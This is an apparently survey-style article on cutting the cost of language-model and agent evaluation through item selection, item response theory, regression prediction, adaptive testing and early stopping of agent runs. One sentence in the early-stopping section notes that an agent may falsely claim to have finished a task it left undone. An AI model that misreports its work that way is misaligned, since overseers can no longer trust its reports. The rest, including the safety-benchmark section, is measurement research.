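An item with a = 2 has an information of 1.00 for a model whose ability matches its difficulty, but only 0.07 for a model two units more able, which passes 98 percent of the time. The information of an item with a = 1 never exceeds 0.25. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the summed information. A standard error of 0.5 therefore requires four well-matched items with a = 2, or sixteen with a = 1.

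*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) made this approach popular for language models. After estimating a and b from the reference models, the evaluator gives a new model the subset, estimates the model's θ, and uses the formula to calculate its expected score on each item it did not take. A second version averages this prediction with a cluster-weighted one. The paper concludes that a small fraction of the items, sometimes a hundredth, gives an accurate estimate, and supplies ready-made subsets of popular benchmarks.

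In 2025, Kipnis and colleagues published metabench, which draws its items from several benchmarks. According to Bowyer and colleagues, it splits the range of abilities into bins, selects the most informative item for each bin, and predicts scores with a generalised additive model. It needs many reference models to estimate the item parameters well, and it tended to do poorly in Bowyer and colleagues' tests, which used at most 52 reference models.

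The formula also allows an evaluator to choose items during the test. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) always choose the item with the highest information at the model's current ability estimate, so weak models get easier items than strong ones. They estimated the item parameters from 102 models and applied the method to successive training checkpoints of six others. One of their measures was the gap between a checkpoint's predicted rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same capability.

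| Items per benchmark | Fixed subset | Rank gap, fixed | Rank gap, adaptive | Fluctuation, fixed | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Clustering | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 8.7 | 30.5 | 6.1 |
| 143 | metabench | 8.7 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

Fluctuation is the total movement of the score from checkpoint to checkpoint, relative to its overall change during training. Adaptive testing made the scores much steadier but ranked the checkpoints barely better than metabench did. It also gives every model a different set of items, so it doesn't produce a list of summary statistics that an evaluator could publish or use as regression columns.

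### Relevant items that do not overlap

Bowyer and colleagues take their selection rule from the wider literature on choosing predictors. It is called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR, and it uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty of a variable. Measured in bits, a fair coin has an entropy of 1. Mutual information is 0 when two variables are unrelated, and unlike a correlation it also detects relations that are not linear.

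The rule starts with the item that has the highest mutual information with the full score Y. At each later step it adds the item Xᵢ with the highest ratio

I(Xᵢ, Y) / (average of I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) over the items Xⱼ already chosen).

The numerator is the item's relevance and the denominator its redundancy. Take eight reference models and four candidate items from a longer benchmark. To keep the arithmetic short, the target here is only whether a model's full score is high or low. (Bowyer and colleagues use the score itself, with an estimator based on nearest neighbours.)

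| Model | A | B | C | D | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | low |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | low |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | low |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | low |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | high |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | high |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | high |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | high |

Item A misclassifies only model 8, so it has the highest relevance and enters first. The second step compares the other three:

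| Item | Relevance (bits) | Information shared with A (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.549 | | chosen first |
| B | 0.311 | 0.467 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.189 | 0.049 | 3.87 |
| D | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.00 |

C enters second, although B is more relevant on its own. Every model that passes B also passes A, and all the models that pass A have high scores, so B adds nothing once A is known. A and B together carry 0.549 bits of information about the full score, the same as A alone, while A and C carry 0.750.

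The ratio is unreliable when there are few models. Two unrelated pass-or-fail items appear to share about 0.72/M bits by chance, where M is the number of models. That is 0.09 bits with eight models, 0.05 with 15 and 0.01 with 50. In the toy table, C and A share 0.049 bits, which is less than chance would produce on average. Dividing by such a small and uncertain number can rank a mediocre item first.

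### What the comparison found

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on pass-or-fail results from two leaderboards, one with 448 models on seven benchmarks and one with about 80 models on six. They used 15, 30 or 50 reference models and subsets of 5, 10 and 15 percent of the items, and repeated everything on five random splits. They drew the reference models evenly across the range of scores on the full benchmarks. As a result, few test models were much stronger or weaker than every reference model.

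For the second stage they used ridge regression or kernel ridge regression. The kernel version replaces the table of item scores with a table of similarities between models. With their preferred setting, the similarity of two models is

K = (number of subset items that both pass + 1)²,

and the prediction for a new model is a weighted sum of its similarities to the M reference models. This is equivalent to a ridge regression, under a particular scaling, on all the item scores and all their pairwise products. With 100 items there are 4,950 such products, but the computer only has to solve a system of M equations. Carrella and colleagues gave their elastic net squares and products for the same reason, to capture relations that a plain weighted sum misses.

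The next table gives the results for 30 reference models and 10 percent of the items, averaged over the seven benchmarks of the larger leaderboard. The error is a root mean squared error in percentage points, and the average gives more weight to benchmarks on which models differ less.

| Choice of items | Prediction | Error | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | kernel ridge | 1.93 | 0.835 |
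| mRMR | ridge | 2.22 | 0.823 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | kernel ridge | 2.31 | 0.800 |
| Item response theory (tinyBenchmarks) | formula plus cluster weights | 2.35 | 0.796 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | ridge | 2.48 | 0.776 |
| Random | plain average | 3.54 | 0.770 |
| Clustering | cluster weights | 4.88 | 0.744 |

The best method put about 8 percent of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 13 percent for clustering. Clustering with its original weights did worse than averaging randomly chosen items. When kernel ridge regression replaced the cluster weights, the same items gave results comparable to the best method at 5 percent of the benchmark, so the choice of items was not the main problem. Kernel ridge regression also improved the results from tinyBenchmarks' subsets. An evaluator who already has a subset can therefore improve accuracy considerably just by fitting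 a regularised regression to it.

If the items are well chosen, a plain average of the scores can rank models as well as a regression. In a separate test on items chosen by mRMR, the average's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.825, compared with 0.822 for kernel ridge regression. However, the average is a poor estimate of the full score if the chosen items are harder or easier than the rest.

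mRMR with kernel ridge regression beat the lasso, among other methods, on the pass-or-fail benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues give evidence of a possible reason in an appendix, where they recomputed relevance and redundancy using all the models. The lasso's items were relevant but highly redundant, as were metabench's. This is a little surprising, since the lasso tends to drop the second of two similar items, but it does so only to the extent that the first has already explained the target in the available data, and with 30 models the residuals are a noisy guide to that. The lasso was also at a disadvantage because it can keep only a limited number of items and because the winning method had access to products of scores. Bowyer and colleagues did not test an elastic net, or a lasso followed by a separate ridge regression.

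mRMR's lead depends on the number of reference models. It held with 30 and 50 models, but with very few, tinyBenchmarks' clustering method had the lowest errors, though it was worse at ranking. Bowyer and colleagues attribute this to the items each method picks. mRMR concentrates on items of medium difficulty, which are the most informative if the evaluator can identify them. Clustering picks items across the whole range of difficulty, which is safer when the evaluator can't tell from the data which items are informative. The advantage of kernel ridge regression also shrinks when there are fewer reference models relative to the number of items in the subset.

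mRMR was also not the best method for every kind of score. On summarisation tasks graded on a continuous scale, it was no better than picking the best of many random subsets, and plain ridge regression beat the kernel version. Another test used four sets of programming problems and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Bowyer and colleagues chose the items from single-attempt results and then predicted pass@k for k up to 64. Clustering was clearly the best choice for subsets of 10 and 15 percent. A problem that models solve 20 percent of the time in one attempt has an 89 percent chance of being solved at least once in ten. Items of medium difficulty for one attempt are therefore easy when models get many, so a subset that is good for one target can be mediocre for a closely related one.

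*SparseEval* (2026) supports the emphasis on the prediction step. It refines a set of representative items and learns their weights with a small neural network, which predicted better than linear weights. With 100 items, it did about as well as the comparison methods did with 500. With only 20 percent of the training data, its average error was still below 1 percentage point and its Kendall correlation above 0.90. Clustering without learned weights got worse as the number of items grew.

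### Whether a method reselects the same items

Since accurate predictions don't show that the chosen items are special, Bowyer and colleagues also measured how much the subsets changed between random splits and between different numbers of reference models. For subsets of equal size, their main index simplifies to

(average share of items that two subsets have in common − n/N) / (1 − n/N).

The correction is needed because two random subsets of 50 items out of 1,000 share 2.5 items on average. The index is 0 for that overlap and 1 if the subsets are always identical. If two runs share 25 of their 50 items, the index is 0.47.

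mRMR reselected the same items more often than any competitive method. Clustering was much less stable, and on one science benchmark its predictions fell into two separate bands, depending on which subset a split had produced. tinyBenchmarks' subsets also changed a lot between splits, which may explain why they gave low errors but weaker rankings.

Random selection is also unstable. *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) finds that random subsets often compress a benchmark well but that results vary from draw to draw, and it proposes a method to reduce this variation. For a model that passes half of 1,000 items, sampling theory gives the average over a random 100 a standard error of 4.7 points. Part of this error is common to all models, because an easy subset raises every model's score, so the error affects rankings less than scores. Random subsets combined with ridge regression are a strong baseline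 because benchmarks are highly redundant, which also makes selection possible. However, the regression can fail badly on models stronger than the reference models.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

An evaluator may prefer to drop entire benchmarks and keep the rest intact. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studies this on eleven score matrices with one column per benchmark. The target is the scores on all the omitted benchmarks, rather than a single average. The predictions always come from a linear regression on the selected benchmarks with a small ridge penalty, so differences in R² come from the selection.

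Smola adds benchmarks one at a time and compares two kinds of objective. Coverage objectives reward a selection for predicting the other benchmarks. One of them, explained variance, regresses every benchmark on the selected ones and adds up the R² values. Another, facility location, gives each benchmark credit only for its best single stand-in:

F = Σⱼ (highest correlation between benchmark j and any selected benchmark, or 0 if that is negative).

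Information objectives score a selection by how much information it contains. Entropy favours benchmarks that are poorly predicted by those already selected. Mutual information, as Smola uses it, measures how much information the selected benchmarks give about the unselected ones.

Smola illustrates the difference with seven imaginary benchmarks. Three are near-duplicate chemistry tests, two are weakly related to chemistry, one is a slightly noisy average of those two, and one is an outlier that correlates with nothing. Both coverage objectives pick one chemistry test and then the average, and these two represent every benchmark except the outlier. Entropy picks a chemistry test and then the outlier, which adds new information but predicts no other benchmark. Mutual information picks the average first, because the other benchmarks predict it well, and its third pick is a second chemistry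 test.

The same pattern appeared in real data. The table shows R² on held-out models for the four main matrices when the evaluator runs five benchmarks.

| Matrix | Models × benchmarks | Scores available | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge test, by subject) | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
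| MTEB (text embedding) | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards merged | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress (scores from papers) | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Across all eleven matrices and three selection sizes, facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. The result against entropy was the same. Smola recommended mutual information in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that its advantage over entropy came from a tie broken by rounding errors.

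This is consistent with the success of mRMR, which also uses mutual information, because mRMR measures how much information each item gives about the target and so selects directly for prediction. Smola's version has no separate target, and it can choose a benchmark that is easy to predict over one that predicts others. On the merged leaderboards, it usually picked a chat benchmark first. The other benchmarks together seemed to predict that benchmark with an R² of 0.95, but on its own it predicted them with an R² of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for a test of astronomy knowledge.

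The choice of selection method mattered most when only a few benchmarks could be chosen. On MTEB, facility location beat random choice by 0.157 in R² with one benchmark, but by only 0.023 with five. On BenchPress, no method was significantly better than random choice, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks. The explained-variance selection had an R² of −0.085 on held-out models there, although its estimated correlations implied 0.756. On the merged matrix, every selection method Smola ran also fell to the level of random choice when he kept only a tenth of the models for training.

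Benchmarks also differ in length. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so a selection method that ignores length may use the whole question budget on one large subject. With a budget of 1 percent of all questions, facility location reached an R² of 0.836 when it ranked subjects by gain per question and 0.373 when it ignored length. Random choice reached 0.707. Taking the shortest subjects first was also a strong baseline.

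To test whether a selection goes out of date, Smola chose benchmarks using older models and predicted the results of newer ones. With five benchmarks, facility location was the most accurate on two of three matrices and close to the best on the third, while mutual information was less accurate on all three. Each result comes from a single cutoff date, so it provides little evidence of how long a selection remains useful.

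When Smola left a group of benchmarks out of the selection process, the selected benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones did. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a set chosen to represent capability tests, such as those of mathematics and knowledge, to also represent refusals or honesty.

### Safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues come closest to testing item selection on behaviour. They applied item response theory to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a "pass" and interpreting θ as a model's general tendency to respond safely. They held out ten models at a time and used the rest to estimate the item parameters and choose the items. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the held-out models' rankings on the subset and on the full benchmark, and averaged it over 70 to 100 random splits.

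They tested the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues and several ways to build a fixed subset. Marginal Fisher, the best fixed method based on item response theory, repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the summed standard errors of the reference models' abilities. The table shows the correlations at the point where the adaptive method first reached 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the table gives the correlations for the largest subset tested there.

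| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed subset (marginal Fisher) | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (risky requests) | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (hostile dialogues) | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (clearly harmful requests) | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
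| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The fixed subset clearly beat random items on three benchmarks and did no better on the other three. On AIR-Bench, random subsets caught up at about 50 items, which is still less than 1 percent of the benchmark. On SafetyBench, the best method depended on the number of items. With 19 items, the methods based on item response theory reached about 0.71 and random items reached 0.46, but random items reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed.

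The three benchmarks where selection worked all test how models respond to harmful or risky requests, so the evidence on behaviour is better than the overall count suggests. WMDP and SafetyBench consist of multiple-choice questions. WMDP counts a correct answer as unsafe, so it measures knowledge more than behaviour.

The hostile dialogues show why selection can help with rare behaviour. Most models gave safe answers more than 95 percent of the time. Such a model fails on fewer than 50 of the 1,000 dialogues, so a random subset of 51 will contain fewer than three of its failures on average. Selecting dialogues on which models differ makes it possible to rank these models with far fewer items. But the selection is based on the reference models' failures, so a new model with an unusual weakness could pass all the selected dialogues.

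Spagliardi and colleagues themselves doubt that safety is a single trait, since a model may refuse direct requests and still obey instructions hidden in a document. A subset chosen to estimate one θ won't necessarily preserve such differences. They also reduced graded judgements to safe or unsafe, counting only answers with the highest grade as safe. Their measure compares rankings, so it doesn't show whether an evaluator could use a subset to tell if a model's rate of unsafe answers has crossed a fixed limit.

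The target in all six cases was the full score on the same benchmark. The study shows that some behavioural benchmarks can be shortened, but none of its methods was a penalised regression, so it does not test whether a lasso or an elastic net would choose good items for them. It also covers only single responses to fixed prompts, which cost little to collect. Evaluating 29 models on the two multiple-choice benchmarks cost about $100.

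## Selecting when each evaluation is expensive

The $100 that covered 29 models on two multiple-choice safety benchmarks is less than the typical cost of running one model once on each task in a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software. The median in the cost tables that Ndzomga compiled is $163. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or about $1.84 for each of 21,730 runs.

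| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one pass | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

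Later costs are similar. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the June 2026 costs of evaluating three frontier models. A pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and a pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks include screenshots, cost between $641 and $2,270. At these prices, few evaluators can afford to run dozens of reference models.

### Three budgets

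An evaluator can spend money on more reference models, which add rows to the regression, or on more items or more repeats of the same items, which only make the existing rows more precise.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose the regression has one precisely measured candidate statistic, and n reference models each make r passes through the target benchmark. The variance of the estimated slope is then proportional to

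(s² + v/r) / n,

where s² is the variation in the target that the statistic cannot explain and v is the noise variance of a single pass. If the evaluator can afford N = nr passes in total, this equals (rs² + v)/N, which is lowest when r = 1. With 60 passes, s = 10 points and v = 50 (the most that 50 tasks can produce), 60 models with one pass each give 2.5. Twelve models with five passes each give 9.2, so the slope's variance is nearly four times as large.

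Repeats are still worthwhile when the candidate statistics are themselves noisy agent behaviours, because repeats reduce how much the noise shrinks their coefficients. They are also worthwhile when the evaluator runs out of sufficiently different models to test, since the remaining money can then only go to items and repeats.

Extra items have limits of their own. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs to find out what makes a ranking of models reliable. They define reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between models:

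σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/T + σ²(model × scaffold)/S + σ²(rest)/(TS)],

where T is the number of tasks and S the number of scaffolds. The model × scaffold term measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. More tasks do not reduce it. If it is as large as the variation between models and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, however many tasks each model attempts.

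In the benchmarks where too few scaffolds were the main problem, adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. By contrast, when the aim was to rank models across varied agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

### A test with 14 models

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested whether scores on cheap benchmark items can predict scores on expensive agent benchmarks when few models have results on both. They had 14 models and 19 cheap benchmarks, which contain roughly 60,000 items in total, although the score matrix they describe has 44,238 columns. The targets were the full scores on GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench, in which an agent writes tests that expose software bugs. All models used the same scaffold.

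They compared their method, PACE, with a lasso and with a ridge regression that keeps the 100 items with the largest weights and refits on those. In each round they left out one model and used the other 13 to select items and fit the regression. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points and Spearman correlations, both averaged over the four targets.

| Method | Error, models used in fitting | Correlation, models used in fitting | Error, held-out models | Correlation, held-out models |
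|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.51 | 0.99 | 5.69 | 0.46 |
| Ridge | 0.82 | 0.97 | 5.16 | 0.76 |
| PACE | 2.88 | 0.91 | 3.80 | 0.81 |

The lasso reproduced the known scores almost perfectly but predicted new ones poorly, with an error 11 times as large on held-out models as on the models used for fitting. At the strongest penalty that Song and colleagues tried, the lasso had an error of 7.49 and a correlation of 0.00, presumably because it had dropped nearly every item and was predicting almost the same score for every model. Compared with that error, the best lasso's error was about a quarter lower and PACE's was about half as large.

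The comparison favours the lasso and ridge regression in one respect, because Song and colleagues chose the penalty for each by its error on the held-out models. Nested cross-validation would probably have given slightly worse results for both. They also tuned PACE's settings by held-out validation. If they used the same held-out models both for tuning and for measuring the error, PACE's error of 3.80 is somewhat too low as well.

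PACE had the lowest error on all four targets, but its advantage in ranking was less consistent. On GAIA, ridge regression had the same rank correlation of 0.79 and put slightly more pairs of models in the right order (86 percent against PACE's 83). The results are also very uncertain with only 14 models. PACE's rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified was 0.67, with an approximate 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. Leaving out one model at a time is also a lenient test, because 11 of the 14 models had at least one relative from the same developer in the set (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for example).

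### Why 13 rows are too few for the lasso

If all 44,238 columns were continuous noise, about 45 of them would still have a correlation with the target of at least 0.8 in absolute value across 13 models, and about one would reach 0.9.

The threshold of 2k × log(p − k) rows for identifying k relevant statistics leads to the same conclusion. With 60,000 candidates, the threshold is 22 rows for one relevant statistic and 220 for ten, so 13 rows are too few even in the easiest case. The version in Wainwright's 2006 report adds k + 1 rows, which raises 22 to 24. By the simpler formula, 13 rows could identify a single relevant statistic only in a pool of fewer than about 670.

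PACE's results show that useful predictions are nevertheless possible with far fewer rows than identification would need.

### How PACE selects and predicts

PACE scores every item separately before any regression takes place. It uses two scores.

The first, target relevance, is the absolute Spearman correlation |ρᵢ| between the models' results on item i and their scores on the agent benchmark. The other is leverage, which measures how much an item contributes to the main patterns of difference between models, whether or not those patterns have anything to do with the target. To compute it, Song and colleagues factor the score matrix as X = UΣVᵀ, keep the leading patterns, and add up the squares of the item's entries in V:

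hᵢ = Σ V²(c,i), summed over the patterns c.

The procedure then has four steps.

1. Build a "local" set from the items with the highest |ρᵢ|.
2. Build a "global" set from the items with the highest product hᵢ × |ρᵢ|. If the sets overlap, extend both until they contain 100 different items between them.
3. Within each set, reduce the models' item scores to a few components and fit a ridge regression that predicts the agent score from these components.
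4. Take a weighted average of the two predictions, with a weight tuned for each target.

The same items can rank differently in the two sets. In the local set, an item with a relevance of 0.9 and a leverage of 0.001 ranks above one with a relevance of 0.6 and a leverage of 0.002. In the global set it ranks below, because the products of relevance and leverage are 0.0009 and 0.0012.

Scoring items separately does not remove chance correlations, since the relevance scores come from the same 13 rows. PACE probably predicts better than the lasso because it spreads the weight over more items. A lasso fitted to 13 rows can keep at most 13 items, so one item that correlates by chance can greatly distort the prediction. In a combination of 100 items, many of the chance correlations cancel out in the prediction for a new model. An item's selection among the 100 is therefore weak evidence that it is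 related to agent performance.

### The bootstrap

Song and colleagues also tried to account for noise in the target. A model's score on GAIA depends on which 165 tasks the benchmark contains, so it has a standard error of up to 3.9 points as an estimate of success on such tasks in general. They drew 300 bootstrap samples of each target's tasks, meaning random samples of the same size in which a task can appear more than once. They then computed every model's score on each sample and fitted the regression to all 300 sets of scores together.

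This step reduced the average error from 4.57 to 3.80 and raised the rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.81. The largest difference was on SWE-bench Verified, where the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.67.

The reason for the improvement is less clear than it seems. For a model with item scores x, weights w and B bootstrap scores y₁ to y_B,

Σ(w·x − y_b)² = B(w·x − ȳ)² + a term that does not depend on w,

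where ȳ is the average of the bootstrap scores. With 300 samples, ȳ is almost identical to the original score, so least squares gets practically the same target as before. What does change is the strength of the penalty. Each row now counts 300 times, so a fixed ridge penalty has 300 times less influence. The improvement in score prediction may therefore come from a better effective penalty. The bootstrap has a clearer role when the task is to predict which of two models scores higher, because a close pair gets mixed labels across the samples and so has less influence on the fit.

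### What more items bought

Song and colleagues varied the number of selected items and found that the results changed little. With 25 items, the average error was 4.02 and the rank correlation was 0.83. The error was lowest with 400 items, at 3.30, and rose to 3.44 with 500, so using twenty times as many items reduced it by about 0.6 points. The share of model pairs in the right order improved from 84 to 89 percent. Such small gains would be expected if the number of reference models is the main limit.

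### When a shorter test pays for itself

A shortened benchmark saves money on every later model, but someone has to test the reference models in full first. Ndzomga's tables can be used to calculate when the savings cover that initial expense. The median costs of the six benchmarks listed above add up to $723 per agent, and keeping only tasks of medium difficulty saves $447 of this. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten fully tested agents are enough to start, but a stable selection needs about 15.

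| Agents tested in full | Set-up cost | Later agent at which savings cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,615 | 9th |
| 10 | $7,230 | 17th |
| 15 | $10,845 | 25th |

With 15 reference agents, the evaluator has to test 25 more before the shorter version has paid for itself. The evaluator also needs to run occasional full tests to check that the selection still works. If one later agent in ten takes the full benchmarks, the average saving falls to $402 per agent, and breaking even takes 27 more agents instead of 25. Differences in what agents cost to run matter more. Ndzomga puts the saving between $269 and $871 per agent, depending on the agent's costs, so with the same set-up cost, breaking even would take 41 more agents at the low end or 13 at the high end.

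The set-up cost disappears if other people have already tested the reference agents and published the results for each task, or if the evaluator needed full results for those 15 agents anyway. The evaluator then saves $447 on the first new agent. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, but most benchmark operators release only total scores. Ndzomga asks operators to publish one plain table with a row for every agent and task, because results scattered over nested files take a lot of work to reassemble.

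A similar calculation for PACE gives a less obvious result, because the "cheap" items add up. At the prices that Song and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 19 cheap benchmarks together cost about $890 per model and the four agent benchmarks about $1,270. Running all of them on 14 reference models would bring the set-up cost to roughly $30,000. Each later model needs 100 items per target, at about $1.50 per hundred, so the savings cover the set-up cost at the 24th later model. An evaluator who takes the agent scores from a public leaderboard, as Song and colleagues did, pays only about $12,500 to set up and breaks even at the tenth later model.

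These figures assume that a new model needs to be evaluated only on the selected items, as Song and colleagues state. But they describe the global set as using the new model's entire row of scores to place it among the others. If that is necessary, every new model costs another $890, which eliminates most of the saving.

### Reducing the pool before the regression

Replacing the lasso with PACE's item-by-item screening reduced the error from 5.69 to 3.80 points with the same 13 rows. An evaluator can also reduce the pool without using the target, for example by replacing the items with the 19 benchmark averages. This cannot introduce chance correlations with the target. With 19 candidates, two of them relevant, the threshold is 4 × log(17), or about 11 rows, so 13 would be just enough if the benchmarks were independent. They are correlated, so 13 may be too few, but the regression would at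 least start from a manageable problem. Song and colleagues did not include this baseline, so it is unknown how much of PACE's accuracy depends on selecting individual items.

### Using a model's internal representations

A right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, so results from five reference models can divide a benchmark's items into at most 32 groups. While answering, a language model also produces thousands of internal numbers, called hidden states. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use these numbers to identify similar items.

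They record each reference model's final hidden state on every item and train a small network to map the states of all models into a common 32-dimensional space. The network learns this mapping by predicting whether the model's answer is correct. They average each item's position over the reference models, cluster the items, and keep the most central item of each cluster. To predict a new model's full score, they fit a ridge regression to its results on the selected items, with the share of reference models that solved each item as the only predictor.

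The table shows the Spearman correlation for 30 selected items, averaged over five benchmarks, with the mean absolute error in percentage points in brackets.

| Reference models | Hidden states | tinyBenchmarks | Clustering by right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.860 (5.2) | 0.822 (5.7) | 0.640 (21.0) |
| 10 | 0.868 (4.9) | 0.836 (5.3) | 0.809 (11.6) |
| 15 | 0.860 (4.9) | 0.843 (4.9) | 0.848 (9.1) |
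| 20 | 0.864 (4.9) | 0.828 (5.0) | 0.861 (8.0) |

With hidden states, five reference models are about as useful as 20, while clustering by answers alone fails with five. Hidden states have a smaller advantage over other methods. On the three benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues give full results in the main text, random items had an average correlation of 0.841 and an error of 6.3 points with ten reference models, compared with 0.865 and 4.9 for hidden states. With 200 selected items, the correlations for random items, tinyBenchmarks and hidden states were all between 0.972 and 0.975.

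With only ten reference models, the choice of models also matters. A mixed set gave a correlation of 0.868, while ten models from the Llama and InternVL families gave 0.686. A set of only strong models gave 0.778 and nearly doubled the error, to 9.2 points.

The method needs access to the weights of the reference models, but not of the new model. Half of the 14 models in the PACE study are closed, so the method would have hidden states for only seven. Zhang and colleagues simulated such missing data by hiding the states of half their reference models and estimating them from models with similar answers. The average correlation over all subset sizes fell from 0.842 to 0.833 when they hid models at random, and to 0.805 when they hid the most distinctive ones. Their benchmarks all consist of single questions, whereas an agent run contains many model calls, and it is not yet known which of the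 hidden states would describe the task.

### Choosing items during the test

Adaptive testing reduces the number of items each new model takes. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, its advantage was largest at the smallest budget. The table gives the average gap between a training checkpoint's ranks on two benchmarks of the same ability.

| Items | Random items, plain average | Random items, item response theory | Adaptive items, item response theory |
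|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Much of the improvement comes from scoring the answers with item response theory, which also works with randomly chosen items. Choosing the items adaptively reduces the gap by another 4.0 ranks with ten items but by only 0.1 with 500.

An adaptive test can also stop when the result is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues ended a test once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model on one benchmark, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through, so no fixed number would have suited every checkpoint.

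The saving in items depends on having many reference models. The item parameters came from 102, and few agent benchmarks have that many. Adaptive testing would also slow down agent evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, but an adaptive test can't select the next task until it has the result of the previous one.

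### Stopping runs early

Another approach keeps all the tasks and shortens each run. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps on checks that changed nothing. Their method, EarlyEval, stops a run when its outcome becomes predictable.

The method trains two classifiers on complete logs of earlier agents. One estimates the probability that a run will succeed, and the other estimates the probability that it will fail. Both use features such as the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and the text of recent steps. If either probability has passed a threshold after a step of a new run, the method ends the run and records the predicted outcome.

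On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.95 saved 26 percent of the steps and about a third of the input tokens. The predicted outcomes were right in 95 percent of the stopped runs, and agents' overall success rates changed by 1.1 points on average. A threshold of 0.75 saved 63 percent of the steps but changed success rates by 4.1 points. On two other benchmarks, the settings that Shi and colleagues recommend saved 13 to 25 percent of the steps and changed success rates by about 1 to 2 points. The rank correlation with the full results was between 0.959 and 0.994 in all cases.

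The classifiers worked less well for agents with a new scaffold than for agents with a new model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the saving was 25 percent when only the model was missing from the training logs and 18 percent when only the scaffold was missing.

Early stopping can be combined with item selection because it cuts a different part of the cost. The shorter version of the 50-task software benchmark reduces the median cost from $163 to about $69. If early stopping saved another 26 percent, the cost would be about $51. But early stopping also needs a lot of past data. For SWE-bench Verified alone, Shi and colleagues used 7,805 complete logs from 16 models.

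Early stopping loses information that a behavioural profile may need, and success rates do not show this loss. A stopped run has no final length, total number of tool calls or closing report, so an evaluator cannot use these as candidate statistics. The evaluator also misses anything the agent would have done later, such as claiming to have finished a task it had left undone.

### Choosing tasks without past results

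All the methods described so far need results from earlier models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods from software testing that select tasks using only their descriptions. The most successful, category partition, groups tasks by features such as subject, code repository, presence of an error message and length. It then cycles through the groups, taking one task from each, until the budget runs out.

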